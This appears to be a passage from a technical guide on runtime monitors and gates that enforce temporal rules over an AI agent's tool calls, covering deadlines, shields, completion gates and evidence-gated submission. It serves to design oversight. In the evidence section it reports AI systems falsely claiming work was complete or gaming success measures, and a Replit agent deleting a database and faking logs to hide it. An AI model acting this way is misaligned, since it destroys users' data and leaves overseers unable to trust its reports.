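Some actions take effect at once but can be reversed, such as a refund that the shop can cancel within a day. A monitor could allow the refund and cancel it if no notice follows. But no prefix proves that the notice will never come, so the monitor has to set a deadline, and it may cancel a refund just before the assistant sends the notice.

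## Does adding a deadline make a liveness requirement enforceable?

Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety property, so a monitor can detect every breach. A gate can also prevent the breach if it controls the events that count toward the deadline, as it does when the deadline is a number of calls. But blocking calls can't make the assistant do what the rule requires.

### What a deadline changes

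The shop's rule R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`) is a liveness property, while R3, which sets a limit of three calls for the notice, is a safety property. Researchers call rules like R3 *bounded response*. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (2020) uses a bounded version of F for such limits, where F[*a*,*b*] *p* means that *p* is true at some point between *a* and *b* steps from now. R3 is then G(refund → F[1,3] notify). *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (2023) points out that plain safety formulas can express such a limit only with nested X operators. A limit of 1,000 calls therefore makes a very long formula.

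The owner has to choose a specific number for the deadline. Consider the rule "there is some number *k* such that a `notify` comes within *k* calls of every `refund`". Any finite sequence can continue with `notify, notify, …`, so that every refund is followed by a notice within some fixed number of calls. The rule therefore has no bad prefix and is still a liveness property. It is stricter than R2, because a run in which each refund waits one call longer than the last satisfies R2 but has no bound on the waits. A buffering monitor can enforce R2 but not this rule, because it would release every refund together with its notice, however long the waits became.

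For deadlines measured in time, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a test of a formula's form. They use metric temporal logic, in which U can carry a time limit. A monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each U without a limit stands under an odd number of negations. Written with only ¬, ∧ and U, R2 is

¬(true U (refund ∧ ¬(true U notify))).

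The outer U is under one negation and passes the test. The inner U is under two and would fail, but a time limit exempts it. The result assumes that time keeps advancing, because a run with infinitely many events before the deadline would never reach it.

### R3 at the gate

To enforce R3, a gate only has to track how many calls remain for the oldest refund that has had no notice. Here the assistant issues two refunds and then tries to close the case:

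| Proposed call | Calls left for the notice | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| `refund` | No notice due | Allow |
| `verify` | 3 | Allow |
| `refund` | 2 | Allow |
| `finish` | 1 | Refuse |
| `verify` | 1 | Refuse |
| `notify` | 1 | Allow |

The second refund doesn't extend the deadline of the first, and one notice satisfies both. On the last permitted call, the gate must block everything except `notify`, because any other call would complete a bad prefix. Before that, it must allow every call, since the notice could still come in time.

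If the assistant never proposes `notify`, the gate keeps refusing its calls forever. The calls that took effect are still `refund, verify, refund`, which is not a bad prefix for R3. The gate has prevented the breach, but the customers are never notified.

### A limit in seconds and a limit in steps

Schneider used the availability of a shared resource to show that a monitor may be able to detect a missed deadline but not prevent it. Availability can mean that no user waits for ever for the resource. This is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, they could still get access next.

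Virgil Gligor had proposed a stricter meaning, under which no user waits longer than a fixed maximum waiting time (MWT). If the MWT is measured in seconds, the rule is a safety property, and its bad prefixes are those in which someone has already waited too long. But a monitor that can only stop the target can't enforce it. Time passes whether the target runs or not, so a user who is waiting when the monitor stops the target will still be waiting when the limit expires.

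If the limit is MWT *execution steps*, the monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the target before it exceeds the limit. The user doesn't get the resource in this case either, and the rule holds only because the wait is counted in steps and a stopped target takes none.

Schneider also uses the version with steps as his example of a policy that may force a monitor to end the run. If the resource is unavailable when the limit is reached, no other step by the target would comply.

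### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Basin and colleagues built this difference into the theory of enforcement. They divide actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and *observable* ones, which it can see but not prevent. They compare two rules:

- After a `fail`, there must be no `login` for at least three time units.
- A `deliver` must follow every `request` within three time units.

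A `tick` marks each time unit. Ticks and failures are only observable, and the other actions are controllable. Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense. A monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing every `login` until enough ticks have passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule. After `request, tick, tick, tick`, a `deliver` could still arrive in time, so a transparent monitor doesn't intervene. If another `tick` comes instead, the rule is broken, and the monitor can't prevent that tick.

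Their generalised definition of safety captures this. Let *U* be the set of traces that can occur, which here are the infinite traces with infinitely many ticks and all their finite prefixes. Let *O* be the set of observable actions. A property *P* is *(U, O)-safety* if every trace in *U* that violates *P* has a finite prefix *x* such that

1. no continuation of *x* lies in both *P* and *U*, and
2. *x* does not end with an action in *O*.

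If every trace can occur and *O* is empty, this is the ordinary definition of safety for finite and infinite traces. The second condition ensures that the monitor can still act when the violation becomes certain. The trace `request, tick, tick, tick, tick` violates the delivery rule. Its only prefixes that do not end with a tick are the empty one and `request`. Both can still be extended to traces that comply, so the delivery rule is not (U, O)-safety.

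Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is (U, O)-safety, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide whether a given finite sequence can begin a complying trace in *U*. (They assume that an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in *U*.) They also determined how hard it is to decide whether a rule is enforceable:

| Form of the rule | Deciding whether it is enforceable |
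|---|---|
| Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton | Undecidable |

Time limits make the problem harder because the method has to unfold them tick by tick, and a limit of a million ticks takes only seven digits to write. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, which lets it express rules such as "after a failure, undo all earlier actions in reverse order". A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may occur halfway through the undoing.

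A gate that can only block calls can't enforce a shop rule that a notice must follow every refund within ten minutes, just as it can't enforce the delivery rule.

### Getting the notice sent

A monitor can enforce more if it can make calls itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes an enforcer that has a clock and can instruct a system to cause some actions and suppress others. Which actions it can cause depends on the system's functions and its interface with the enforcer.

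A deadline makes the power to insert notices much more useful. Under R2, a monitor that inserts notices may duplicate the assistant's own, because it has no last moment to wait for. Under R3, the monitor can wait until one call remains and send the notice only if the assistant proposes something else, which leaves every compliant run unchanged.

| What the monitor can do | Deadline in calls | Deadline in minutes |
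|---|---|---|
| Only observe | Reports the breach | Reports the breach |
| Refuse calls | Prevents the breach, but the notice may never come | Can't prevent the breach once the refund has gone out |
| Refuse calls and send notices | Sends the notice at the last permitted call | Sends the notice shortly before the time runs out |

An assistant that crashes after a refund makes no further calls, so a deadline counted in calls never expires and the monitor is never triggered. A deadline in minutes still expires after a crash, so an owner who worries about crashes needs a clock and a monitor that can send the notice.

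If the monitor can't make the required call, it can still tell the assistant what to do. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks an AI agent's tool calls and suggests a suitable next call when it refuses one. On 57 retail tasks, the language model Gemma 4 completed 16% correctly in all five attempts without a guard, 19% to 21% with three guards that don't guide the agent this way, and 40% with MENTOR's written advice. Anand and colleagues observed that agents under the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call. The guards also differ in how they obtain and check their rules, so the advice may not account for the whole gap. The agent can also ignore the advice, so this approach doesn't guarantee that it will make the required call.

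### Enforcement as a game

Tools can also fail. Suppose R3 required a *successful* `notify` within three calls, and the mail server determined whether each attempt succeeds. The prefix `refund, verify, verify` is not bad, because the next call could be a successful `notify`. A gate that refuses only bad prefixes would therefore allow both `verify` calls, leaving the assistant only one attempt at `notify`. If the server rejects that attempt, the assistant misses the deadline.

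Researchers model this problem as a game between a system and its environment. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses such games to build *shields*, components that correct a system's outputs before they take effect. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, where the lights must never be green for both roads and must both be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield must correct a wrong output immediately, without halting the system or delaying its output, and should interfere as little as possible. After an error, it may depart from the controller's outputs for at most *k* steps in a row, but a second error during that time removes the limit.

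In each round of the game, the environment chooses an input and the system then chooses an output. The system wins if it never leaves the safe states. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. A program can find it as follows:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state in which some input leaves the system with no output that keeps it in the set.
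3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

A shield can then let through every action that stays in the winning region and block the rest, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes. In the shop's game, the assistant chooses each call and the mail server determines the result of each `notify`. What the shield allows depends on how often the server can fail in a row:

| Most failures in a row | What the shield allows |
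|---|---|
| 0 | After a refund, any two calls, then `notify` |
| 1 | After a refund, any one call, then `notify` until it succeeds |
| 2 | After a refund, only `notify` until it succeeds |
| 3 or more | No refunds |

A state lies outside the winning region if the environment can force a breach from it. A run can enter such a state well before it reaches a bad prefix. Because the shield must guarantee compliance whatever the environment does, it refuses some calls that would have turned out well. For example, if the server can fail twice in a row, the shield refuses `verify` straight after a refund, even though `refund, verify, notify` would comply if the first notice got through.

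Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, study enforcers that can change a program's inputs and outputs but can't delay or halt it. Such an enforcer can enforce a safety property if and only if every non-violating state in the property's automaton has at least one transition to a non-violating state. This condition is weaker than the one for winning the game, because the enforcer can change an input that has no safe output.

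Some safety properties fail even this condition. In one of Pinisetty and colleagues' examples, every first event is acceptable but every second event breaks the rule, so an enforcer that can't halt the program can't avoid a violation after the first event. Other properties can be repaired by treating each dead-end state as a violation and repeating this until none remain, which makes the property stricter. If the starting state turns out to be a dead end, the property can't be repaired.

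A deadline makes the game easier to solve. According to *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), a program can solve a safety game with *m* states and *n* transitions in time proportional to *m* + *n*. Büchi games, in which the system must reach certain states infinitely often, take time proportional to *m* × *n*. However, the safety game needs extra states to keep track of the time left before the deadline.

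Sometimes the environment creates a deadline that nobody wrote down. Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Reactive Safety*, describe a coffee machine with two rules:

- After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must signal a failure at the next step or eventually brew.
- After someone presses the emergency button, the machine must never brew again.

Together these rules are not a safety property in the ordinary sense, because brewing has no time limit. But if the machine delays brewing, someone may press the emergency button first, and then it can no longer keep both rules. To be sure of complying, it must respond at the next step. Ehlers and Finkbeiner call such requirements *reactive safety* properties and show how to translate them into ordinary safety properties that mean the same for every system with those inputs and outputs. For this machine, they propose that it always signal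 a failure. That is stricter than necessary, because the machine can also start brewing at the next step if nobody has pressed the emergency button.

Anand and colleagues build a game of this kind for AI agents, in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment chooses its result. Their guard blocks any call that breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable.

### A cap on calls is a deadline for everything

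Suppose software stops the assistant after 20 calls. F notify then means "a notice within 20 calls", and every other "eventually" likewise gets a limit. A gate for R2 must refuse a refund on call 20, because no notice could follow it. If a refund still has no notice when one call remains, the gate must refuse everything except `notify`.

When a rule requires several calls, a violation can become certain well before the assistant reaches the cap. Let *m* be the number of required calls still missing and *b* the number of calls left before the cap. A violation is certain as soon as *b* < *m*. Until then, the assistant can still comply if every call works the first time.

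For example, suppose the assistant must call `verify`, `refund`, `notify` and `finish` in that order, with other calls allowed in between, and has six calls left:

| Call | Budget left | Required calls missing | Spare calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| `verify` | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| `verify` | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| `notify` | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| `verify` | 2 | 3 | Violation certain |

The early `notify` doesn't count because it comes before the refund. The last `verify` makes the violation certain, even though the assistant has two calls left. A gate must refuse that call and then allow only `refund`, `notify` and `finish`, in that order. If the budget had been three calls, the violation would have been certain before the first call.

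If meeting the requirement still takes *m* calls, a monitor can report the failure when only *m* − 1 calls remain in the budget. It can report a missing sequence of four calls with three calls left, but a single missing notice only when none are left.

This calculation assumes that a refused call doesn't count against the budget. If the software counts every proposal, the budget behaves like Basin and colleagues' clock. With three calls left and three required, a single refused `verify` makes the violation certain. The gate could keep some calls in reserve for refusals, but an assistant that keeps proposing the wrong call will exhaust any reserve. Caps on running time or on the amount of text the model may generate have the same problem.

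The gate must also reserve calls for retries. If each of the four required calls may fail once before it works, the gate can guarantee that all four succeed only if it starts restricting the assistant when eight calls remain.

### Deadlines that are too short or too long

Any run that meets a deadline for the notice also satisfies R2, but many runs that satisfy R2 miss the deadline. Suppose that after a refund the assistant normally updates the order, checks the stock and writes a report, then sends the notice on the fifth call. With a limit of three calls, in every ordinary case a monitor would raise a false alarm and a gate would refuse the third call. Forcing the assistant to send the notice earlier might even do harm if the text depended on work not yet done.

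With a limit of 50 calls, ordinary cases would pass. But if the assistant omitted the notice, a monitor would report nothing until the fiftieth call, and the assistant could pay out dozens more refunds before then. A gate would prevent the breach, but it would also let the first 49 calls through. Rule languages for agents can make such limits easy to write, as AgentLTL does with its `WithinSteps` operator, but the owner still has to choose the number.

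An owner could estimate the deadline from earlier waits. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, propose a monitor that makes predictions this way when the trace so far doesn't settle whether the rule holds. It counts how many steps the system took to satisfy or violate parts of the rule earlier in the trace, and compares the longest of these waits with the current one. If earlier notices came two, four and three calls after their refunds, a wait of ten calls looks suspicious but a wait of three does not.

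Such a prediction can be wrong, and at the first refund of a run it is based on little evidence, so it is better suited to alerting a person than to cancelling a payment. An owner can combine the two approaches by setting an early threshold for a warning and a later, fixed deadline at which the gate blocks everything except the notice.

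## How is an open requirement settled when the run ends?

When a run ends, any requirement still open has failed, because no further call can meet it. R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`) can therefore be decided at the end of the run, although no monitor can decide it while the assistant might continue. If the assistant has to ask before it ends the run, a gate can check whether R2 would hold if the run ended there, and refuse the request while a `notify` is missing.

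### LTL on traces that end

LTLf is LTL for finite, completed traces. The formulas look the same, but the operators look no further than the last event.

| Formula | True at a position when | Value at the last event |
|---|---|---|
| F *p* | *p* is true there or at a later position, up to the last | Same as *p* |
| G *p* | *p* is true there and at every later position, up to the last | Same as *p* |
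| *p* U *q* | *q* is true there or later, and *p* at every position before that | Same as *q* |
| *p* W *q* | *p* U *q* is true, or *p* stays true up to the last event | Same as *p* ∨ *q* |
| Strong next | There is a next position, and *p* is true there | False |
| Weak next | If there is a next position, *p* is true there | True |

A program can evaluate any formula by starting at the last event, where the right-hand column gives the values, and working backwards. At each earlier position, F *p* is true if *p* is true there or F *p* is true at the next position. The other operators work similarly. The program reaches the first event after finitely many steps, so every rule comes out either true or false.

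In De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, X is the strong next, which requires a next step. *LeanLTL* (2025) expresses the weak next as (X *p*) ∨ ¬X true, which means that either *p* holds at the next step or there is no next step. The two forms are equivalent on infinite traces, so anyone moving a rule to finite traces has to choose between them.

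The choice between the strong and weak next matters for R3 (a `notify` within three calls after every `refund`). A run that ends after `verify, refund, finish` violates R3 under the strong next, because no `notify` came, but complies under the weak next, because the run ended before the three calls were up. The shop presumably wants the strong next, since the weak one would let the assistant avoid sending notices by finishing early.

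Repeating the last event forever, as in the first section, turns a finished run into an infinite trace. This gives the same answers as LTLf for formulas without X, but the answers can differ when a formula contains X. For example, when evaluated at a final `finish` event, the formula `X finish` is true on the infinite trace but false in LTLf.

### What "infinitely often" becomes

On an infinite trace, GF *a* means that *a* occurs infinitely often, and FG *a* means that *a* is always true from some point on. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both mean only that *a* is true at the last event. GF *a* requires an *a* at or after every position, so *a* must be true at the last event, and that is enough for every earlier position too. FG *a* requires *a* to be true from some point through the last event, and that point can be the last event.

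An engineer who copies GF verify from the specification of a server that never stops therefore gets a different rule, which requires the run to end with `verify`. An infinite run can satisfy GF verify ∧ GF notify by alternating the two calls, but no finite run can, because its last call would have to be both.

R2 is still useful because it joins G and F through a condition. On a finite trace, it means that a notice follows every refund before the run ends.

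### Finished traces and unfinished ones

The calls `verify, refund` violate R2 if the run is over and leave it open otherwise. This is why Amjad and colleagues prefer infinite traces for monitoring. Good and bad prefixes already describe everything that can be settled before a run ends.

They also point out that if traces can be either finite or infinite, a monitor can no longer assume that another event will come. On infinite traces, one call always decides the rule "the first call is `verify`". But if the assistant may stop before its first call, the empty run needs a verdict too. A final verdict on the empty run would have to hold for every run, because every run begins with the empty run. This is possible only for the rule that every run keeps and the rule that every run breaks. Aceto and colleagues had shown that these are the only strongly monitorable rules in such a setting.

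This argument works well for servers and controllers that nobody expects to stop. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) treats business processes differently, because each instance of a process should eventually reach an end state. The monitor therefore sees a prefix of a finite trace whose length is unknown. The same is true for an assistant that handles a single complaint.

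Both groups agree that a monitor shouldn't treat an unfinished run as finished, but they disagree about which continuations it should consider. For the shop's four rules, the same prefixes are good or bad either way. For GF verify ∧ GF notify, however, every prefix is bad if the run must end, and none is bad if it must continue for ever.

### Four verdicts during a run

R2 is a very common kind of rule, and a monitor that answers "undecided" after every call isn't much help with it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, therefore proposed a logic called RV-LTL with four verdicts. It keeps *true* and *false* and divides "undecided" into two:

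- *Presumably true* if the rule would hold if the run stopped now.
- *Presumably false* if the rule would fail if the run stopped now.

Bauer and colleagues wanted a monitor to give a final verdict as soon as no continuation could change it, and not before. The two "presumably" verdicts can be revised, so the monitor may give them earlier.

After `verify, refund`, R2 is presumably false, and after a `notify` it is presumably true again. During a run, an overseer can infer from "presumably false" that some refund still has no notice. This is particularly useful just before stopping the assistant, because it shows which rules the stop would break.

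A "presumably" verdict doesn't predict what the assistant is likely to do. R4 (a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card`) is presumably false from the first `verify` of a normal run. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. The verdict changes with every flash, although the light is working correctly. By contrast, if the shop wants a separate notice for each customer and the assistant always has at least one complaint in progress, the rule stays presumably false throughout, even if every customer is notified within minutes.

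Amjad and colleagues also state that an undecided safety property can only be presumably true. That holds for R1 (no `refund` before a `verify`), but not for R3 with the strong next, which is presumably false between a refund and its notice.

### How business software does it

Companies have monitored their processes in this way for years. The Declare language describes a process by its rules instead of a fixed sequence of tasks, so staff can work in any order the rules allow. The rules are LTLf formulas, mostly drawn from a catalogue of patterns. The *response* pattern has the same form as R2.

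De Giacomo and colleagues describe a ticket office where a customer can pay, accept the terms, collect a ticket or cancel. Among the rules are these:

- A customer who pays must later collect a ticket.
- A customer who pays must accept the terms, before or after paying.
- No customer may both collect a ticket and cancel.

A separate monitor watches each rule, and another watches all the rules together. Their verdicts are those of RV-LTL, though the paper calls them permanent and temporary. Here a customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels:

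| Event | Ticket after payment | Terms accepted | Not both ticket and cancellation | All rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Presumably true | Presumably true | Presumably true | Presumably true |
| Pay | Presumably false | Presumably false | Presumably true | Presumably false |
| Accept | Presumably false | True | Presumably true | Presumably false |
| Cancel | Presumably false | True | Presumably true | False |
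| End of the process | False | True | True | False |

The cancellation makes a violation certain, because the customer must now collect a ticket but is not allowed to. None of the three separate monitors detects this, since each rule could still hold on its own. When the process ends, the remaining "presumably" verdicts become final.

Each monitor is a single finite-state machine with coloured states. A program builds the machine that accepts the compliant finite traces, then finds which states can be reached from each state. An accepting state is coloured "true" if every state reachable from it is also accepting, and "presumably true" otherwise. Non-accepting states are coloured "false" or "presumably false" in the same way. The monitor can also list the tasks that would lead straight to a "false" state, so staff can see what they may not do next.

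### The completion gate

De Giacomo and colleagues also allow *metaconstraints*, rules that depend on another rule's current verdict. In one example, a customer can't collect the ticket while the rule about accepting the terms is presumably false. A monitor can't make the customer accept the terms, but it can withhold the ticket until they do.

A *completion gate* does the same with the end of a run. Suppose that `finish` really does end the run and that the assistant has no other way to end it. For runs that end, "call `notify` eventually" then amounts to "never call `finish` without having called `notify`":

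¬finish W notify

F notify has no bad prefix, but this rule has one, which is any sequence that reaches `finish` without a `notify`. For R2 the corresponding rule is

G(refund → (¬finish W notify)).

It is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing `finish` while a refund has no notice:

| Proposed call | R2 if the run ended with this call | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| `verify` | True | Allow |
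| `refund` | False | Allow |
| `finish` | False | Refuse |
| `verify` | False | Allow |
| `notify` | True | Allow |
| `finish` | True | Allow |

The gate acts on the middle column only when the proposed call is `finish`. Blocking other calls on this basis made refunds impossible, but `finish` really is the last event, so the LTLf result is correct here. Every run that ends through the gate satisfies R2, and the gate leaves compliant finished runs unchanged. It needs no buffer for held calls, and the owner doesn't have to choose a deadline. However, the notice may come as late as the second-last call, long after the refund.

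The gate has to refuse `finish` and let the assistant continue, because stopping the assistant would itself end the run without the notice.

The same method works for any LTLf rule, but some rules would keep the assistant from ever finishing. GF verify requires the last call to be `verify`, but the last call is always `finish`. The two departments' rules also prevent the assistant from finishing once a card number has been emailed, because one requires a notice and the other forbids it. A `notify` tool that has stopped working has the same effect. A practical gate therefore needs another way to end the run, such as handing the case to a person.

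*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that uses a milder form of this check. A rule like R2 stays open during the session. At the end, the monitor sends the agent a message requesting each missing action, and any rule still unmet after that counts as failed. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the agent's environment met the conditions a safety rule assumes, the final check finds a violation of that rule exactly when some prefix had already made the violation certain. Only other rules, such as R2, need the final check.

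### Runs that never reach the gate

If the assistant crashes after `verify, refund`, it has never called `finish` without a notice, so the gate's rule holds. R2 doesn't, and the customer hears nothing. The gate can't help in several other cases either:

| What happens | Why the gate can't help | What the owner can add |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant crashes | It never proposes `finish` | A separate program that detects the crash and sends the notice |
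| A time limit expires | Other software ends the run without asking the gate | A check for open refunds shortly before the limit |
| The budget of calls runs out | The run ends on some other call | Calls held in reserve for the notice |
| The assistant never asks to finish | It can go on making other calls | A limit on calls or time |
| The service has no planned end | There is no `finish` | A gate on closing each case |

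The last remedy follows business software, where a process may run for years but each booking has an end. Similarly, a support agent that works around the clock can call `close_case` for each complaint, and the gate checks only that complaint's refunds.

An agent may also give up after a refusal. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, on healthcare tasks, the agent was told that its call had been blocked and could have tried again, but did not. Many agents end a run by writing a final message. The software around such an agent has to treat that message as a request to finish, or the agent will bypass the gate.

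### Evidence that the work was done

A completion gate for R2 checks the trace for a `notify` call. The call shows that the assistant tried to send a notice, but the mail server may have rejected it. The assistant's own report that it told the customer is even weaker evidence.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, propose that the software around an agent should accept a task as complete only if the trace contains evidence that a program can check. They call this *evidence-gated submission*. It works as follows:

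1. The software records every event with its type, time and content, plus a hash, which is a short code computed from the event and the previous hash. Changing an earlier event invalidates all the hashes after it.
2. Someone lists in advance what evidence the task requires.
3. When the agent submits its work, the software looks for events that meet each requirement and runs a *verifier* on them. A verifier is a deterministic program that can consult outside records but not the agent's internal state.
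4. The software accepts the work only if every requirement has a verified event.

Ng and colleagues call evidence *hard* if a verifier can judge it and *soft* if it depends on trusting what the model wrote. A model's written reasoning is soft. Hard evidence for a software patch would be a new run of the developer's tests. For a legal brief, it would be a lookup of each cited case, and in the shop, it could be a delivery record from the mail server.

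"Never accept a submission without the evidence" is again a safety rule, since accepting an unproven submission completes a bad prefix. This gate differs from the simpler completion gate in what it checks before it lets the run end.

To support the proposal, Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases in which an AI system presented its work as correct or complete when it was not. One of them, a disputed report about Amazon's Kiro agent, they count separately. The other 31 had to be real, dated and publicly documented, contain a claim of success that known facts contradicted, and have two independent sources. One is the court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They sorted all 32 cases by what went wrong and by the least evidence that would have exposed the false claim:

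| What went wrong | Cases | Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 13 | Lookup of a citation | 8 |
| Broken result | 8 | Captured log | 8 |
| Harmful side effect | 5 | Test run | 7 |
| Partly finished work | 4 | Human approval | 5 |
| Gaming of the success measure | 2 | State of an outside system | 3 |
| | | Screenshot | 1 |

(The rows of the two halves don't correspond.)

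The cases show that false claims of completion take many forms and that fairly ordinary checks could have caught them. They don't show how often agents make such claims, because Ng and colleagues selected only failures. They also don't show how often an evidence gate would reject good work.

Few products seem to have such a gate. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 capture tool output and 9 record file changes, but only 2 make acceptance depend on such evidence. These are GitHub's Copilot coding agent, whose gate relies largely on automated tests that developers have set up, and OSWorld, a benchmark rather than a product. Four more have a partial gate. These counts could be too low, because companies may have internal checks that they don't document.

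An evidence gate also can't undo what an agent has already done. When an agent from the company Replit deleted a database and produced false logs to hide it, a check on submission could have exposed the false report, but only an earlier gate on the deletion could have saved the data. Ng and colleagues therefore want evidence gates to work alongside permissions and sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do.

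The evidence can be misleading too. A test that passes or fails at random will sometimes pass bad work, and a set of tests may not cover the fault. Ng and colleagues cite a study of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of patches that had seemed correct failed when researchers ran the developers' full set of tests. For open-ended work such as creative writing, there may be no test. Ng and colleagues would leave the writing unchecked and apply the gate when the agent tries to send the text to someone. A person would approve any action that the agent can't safely repeat.

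## Which rules do guards for AI agents check during a run, and with what results?

Guards for AI agents mostly check prohibitions, ordering rules and limits before each tool call takes effect. They can't establish that a required call is missing while the run may still continue, so they check for it at the end or not at all. In tests, some of these guards nearly eliminate violations of the rules they check. Their effect on how well the agent does its work ranges from a large gain to a large loss.

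### How AgentLTL decides whether to allow a call

AgentLTL, a rule language by Elkoussy and Perez, records the name, arguments, result and position of each tool call. An owner writes one set of rules and can use it to allow or block calls during a run, to score a finished run, or as a reward when training a model.

Elkoussy and Perez call a rule *enforceable* if it has at least one bad prefix, meaning a finite trace that breaks the rule however the run continues. Mixed properties therefore count as enforceable too, even though the gate misses some of their violations.

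The gate handles each proposed call in three steps:

1. It adds the call to a copy of the trace so far.
2. It checks every enforceable rule against this longer trace.
3. If no rule is broken for certain, it lets the call through. Otherwise it logs a warning, refuses the call or stops the run, depending on the severity that the owner has given the rule.

Rules without a bad prefix wait until the run is over. AgentLTL then checks the full set of rules and computes a *compliance score*, using a weight for each rule:

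*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Suppose the shop adopts the following four rules, with weights taken from AgentLTL's own benchmark:

| Rule | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| InOrder(verify, refund, notify) | The three calls occur in this order, possibly with others in between | 4 |
| Before(verify, refund) | Both calls occur, and the first `verify` precedes the first `refund` | 3 |
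| CalledN(refund, 1, =) | There is exactly one `refund` | 3 |
| BranchCalled(notify, email_card) | There is a `notify` and no `email_card` | 2 |

In the run `verify, refund, finish`, no call definitely breaks a rule, so the gate allows all three. The finished run breaks the first and last rules because it lacks a notice, and its score is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. If the assistant starts with `refund` instead, the gate can refuse that call immediately.

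A run can score high even if it breaks an important rule. Without a gate, the run `verify, refund, email_card, notify` scores about 0.83, although the assistant has emailed a card number. AgentLTL also reports the result for each rule separately, and an owner with a rule this important should check those results.

### Which violations the gate can catch

Elkoussy and Perez give BranchCalled as an example of a safety constraint. By its printed definition it is a mixed property, and BranchCalled(notify, email_card) is exactly the shop's R4 (a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card`). Several of the other predicates also combine a prohibition with a requirement:

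| Predicate | What the gate can catch | What only the end of the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Called(*t*) | Nothing | No call to *t* |
| CalledWith(*t*, *a*) | Nothing | No call to *t* with the arguments *a* |
| InOrder(*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) | Nothing | An incomplete sequence |
| Before(*t*₁, *t*₂) | *t*₂ before any *t*₁ | Either call missing |
| BranchCalled(*t*₁, *t*₂) | A call to *t*₂ | No call to *t*₁ |
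| CalledN(*t*, *n*, =) | One call too many | Too few calls |
| CalledN(*t*, *n*, ≤) | One call too many | Nothing |
| WithinSteps(*t*₁, *t*₂, *k*) | No *t*₂ within *k* calls of the first *t*₁ | No *t*₁ at all |

A gate cannot enforce InOrder, because calls in the wrong order do not prevent the assistant from satisfying it later. After `notify, refund`, the assistant can still complete the sequence by calling `verify`, `refund` and `notify`.

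The printed definitions also differ from what a shop owner might expect. R1 (no `refund` before a `verify`) accepts a run in which the customer needs no refund, but Before(verify, refund) rejects it, because a predicate that depends on a missing call counts as false. WithinSteps(refund, notify, 3) rejects the same run for the same reason. It also checks only the first refund, while R3 sets a deadline after every refund.

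AgentLTL also has the temporal operators of LTL, but its built-in predicates apply to the whole trace, not to the call at the current position. The formula G(Called(refund) → F Called(notify)) therefore doesn't express R2, which requires that a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`. A single `notify` anywhere in the trace satisfies the formula, even one sent before the refund. The owner can express R2 only by supplying a custom predicate that tests the current call.

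### Refusals that the definitions don't explain

In their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers, L1 to L6. They report how often each layer triggered the gate in a setting called block-and-warn, which refuses a call and sends the agent a warning:

| Layer | Predicate | Bad prefixes? | Enforcement events |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: choice of branch | BranchCalled | Yes | 1,213 |
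| L2: arguments given in the task | CalledWith | No | 61,111 |
| L3: whole sequence | InOrder | No | 62,811 |
| L4: order of pairs | Before | Yes | 0 |
| L5: number of calls | CalledN with = | Yes | 10,088 |
| L6: exact arguments | Equality of all arguments | Unclear | 0 |

More than nine in ten events come from the two layers whose predicates have no bad prefix. By the paper's definition of enforceable, the gate should have left both layers to the offline score. The predicate Before has bad prefixes, but its layer recorded no events. Elkoussy and Perez say only that no run triggered the L4 and L6 checks, and they don't explain the counts for L2 and L3.

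The figures for L3 suggest that the gate did not evaluate each unfinished trace as if it were finished. A gate that did so would refuse the first call of every run, since a sequence of two or more calls would still be incomplete. Under block-and-warn, an agent can get past a refusal only by repeating the call. The pass rates imply that about 1,840 runs ended with the whole sequence in order, so agents would have had to repeat a refused call at least that many times, but they did so only 680 times in this layer.

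The gate may also have used stricter checks than the printed ones. A sample of AgentLTL's output lists, under L3, a check that one tool came before another, and a rule of that kind can have bad prefixes. A similar change to L2 might require *every* call to a tool to use approved arguments. Nothing in the paper confirms either change. The experiment below therefore shows how models respond to a gate of this general kind, but not necessarily to the gate as defined.

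### Seven models with and without the gate

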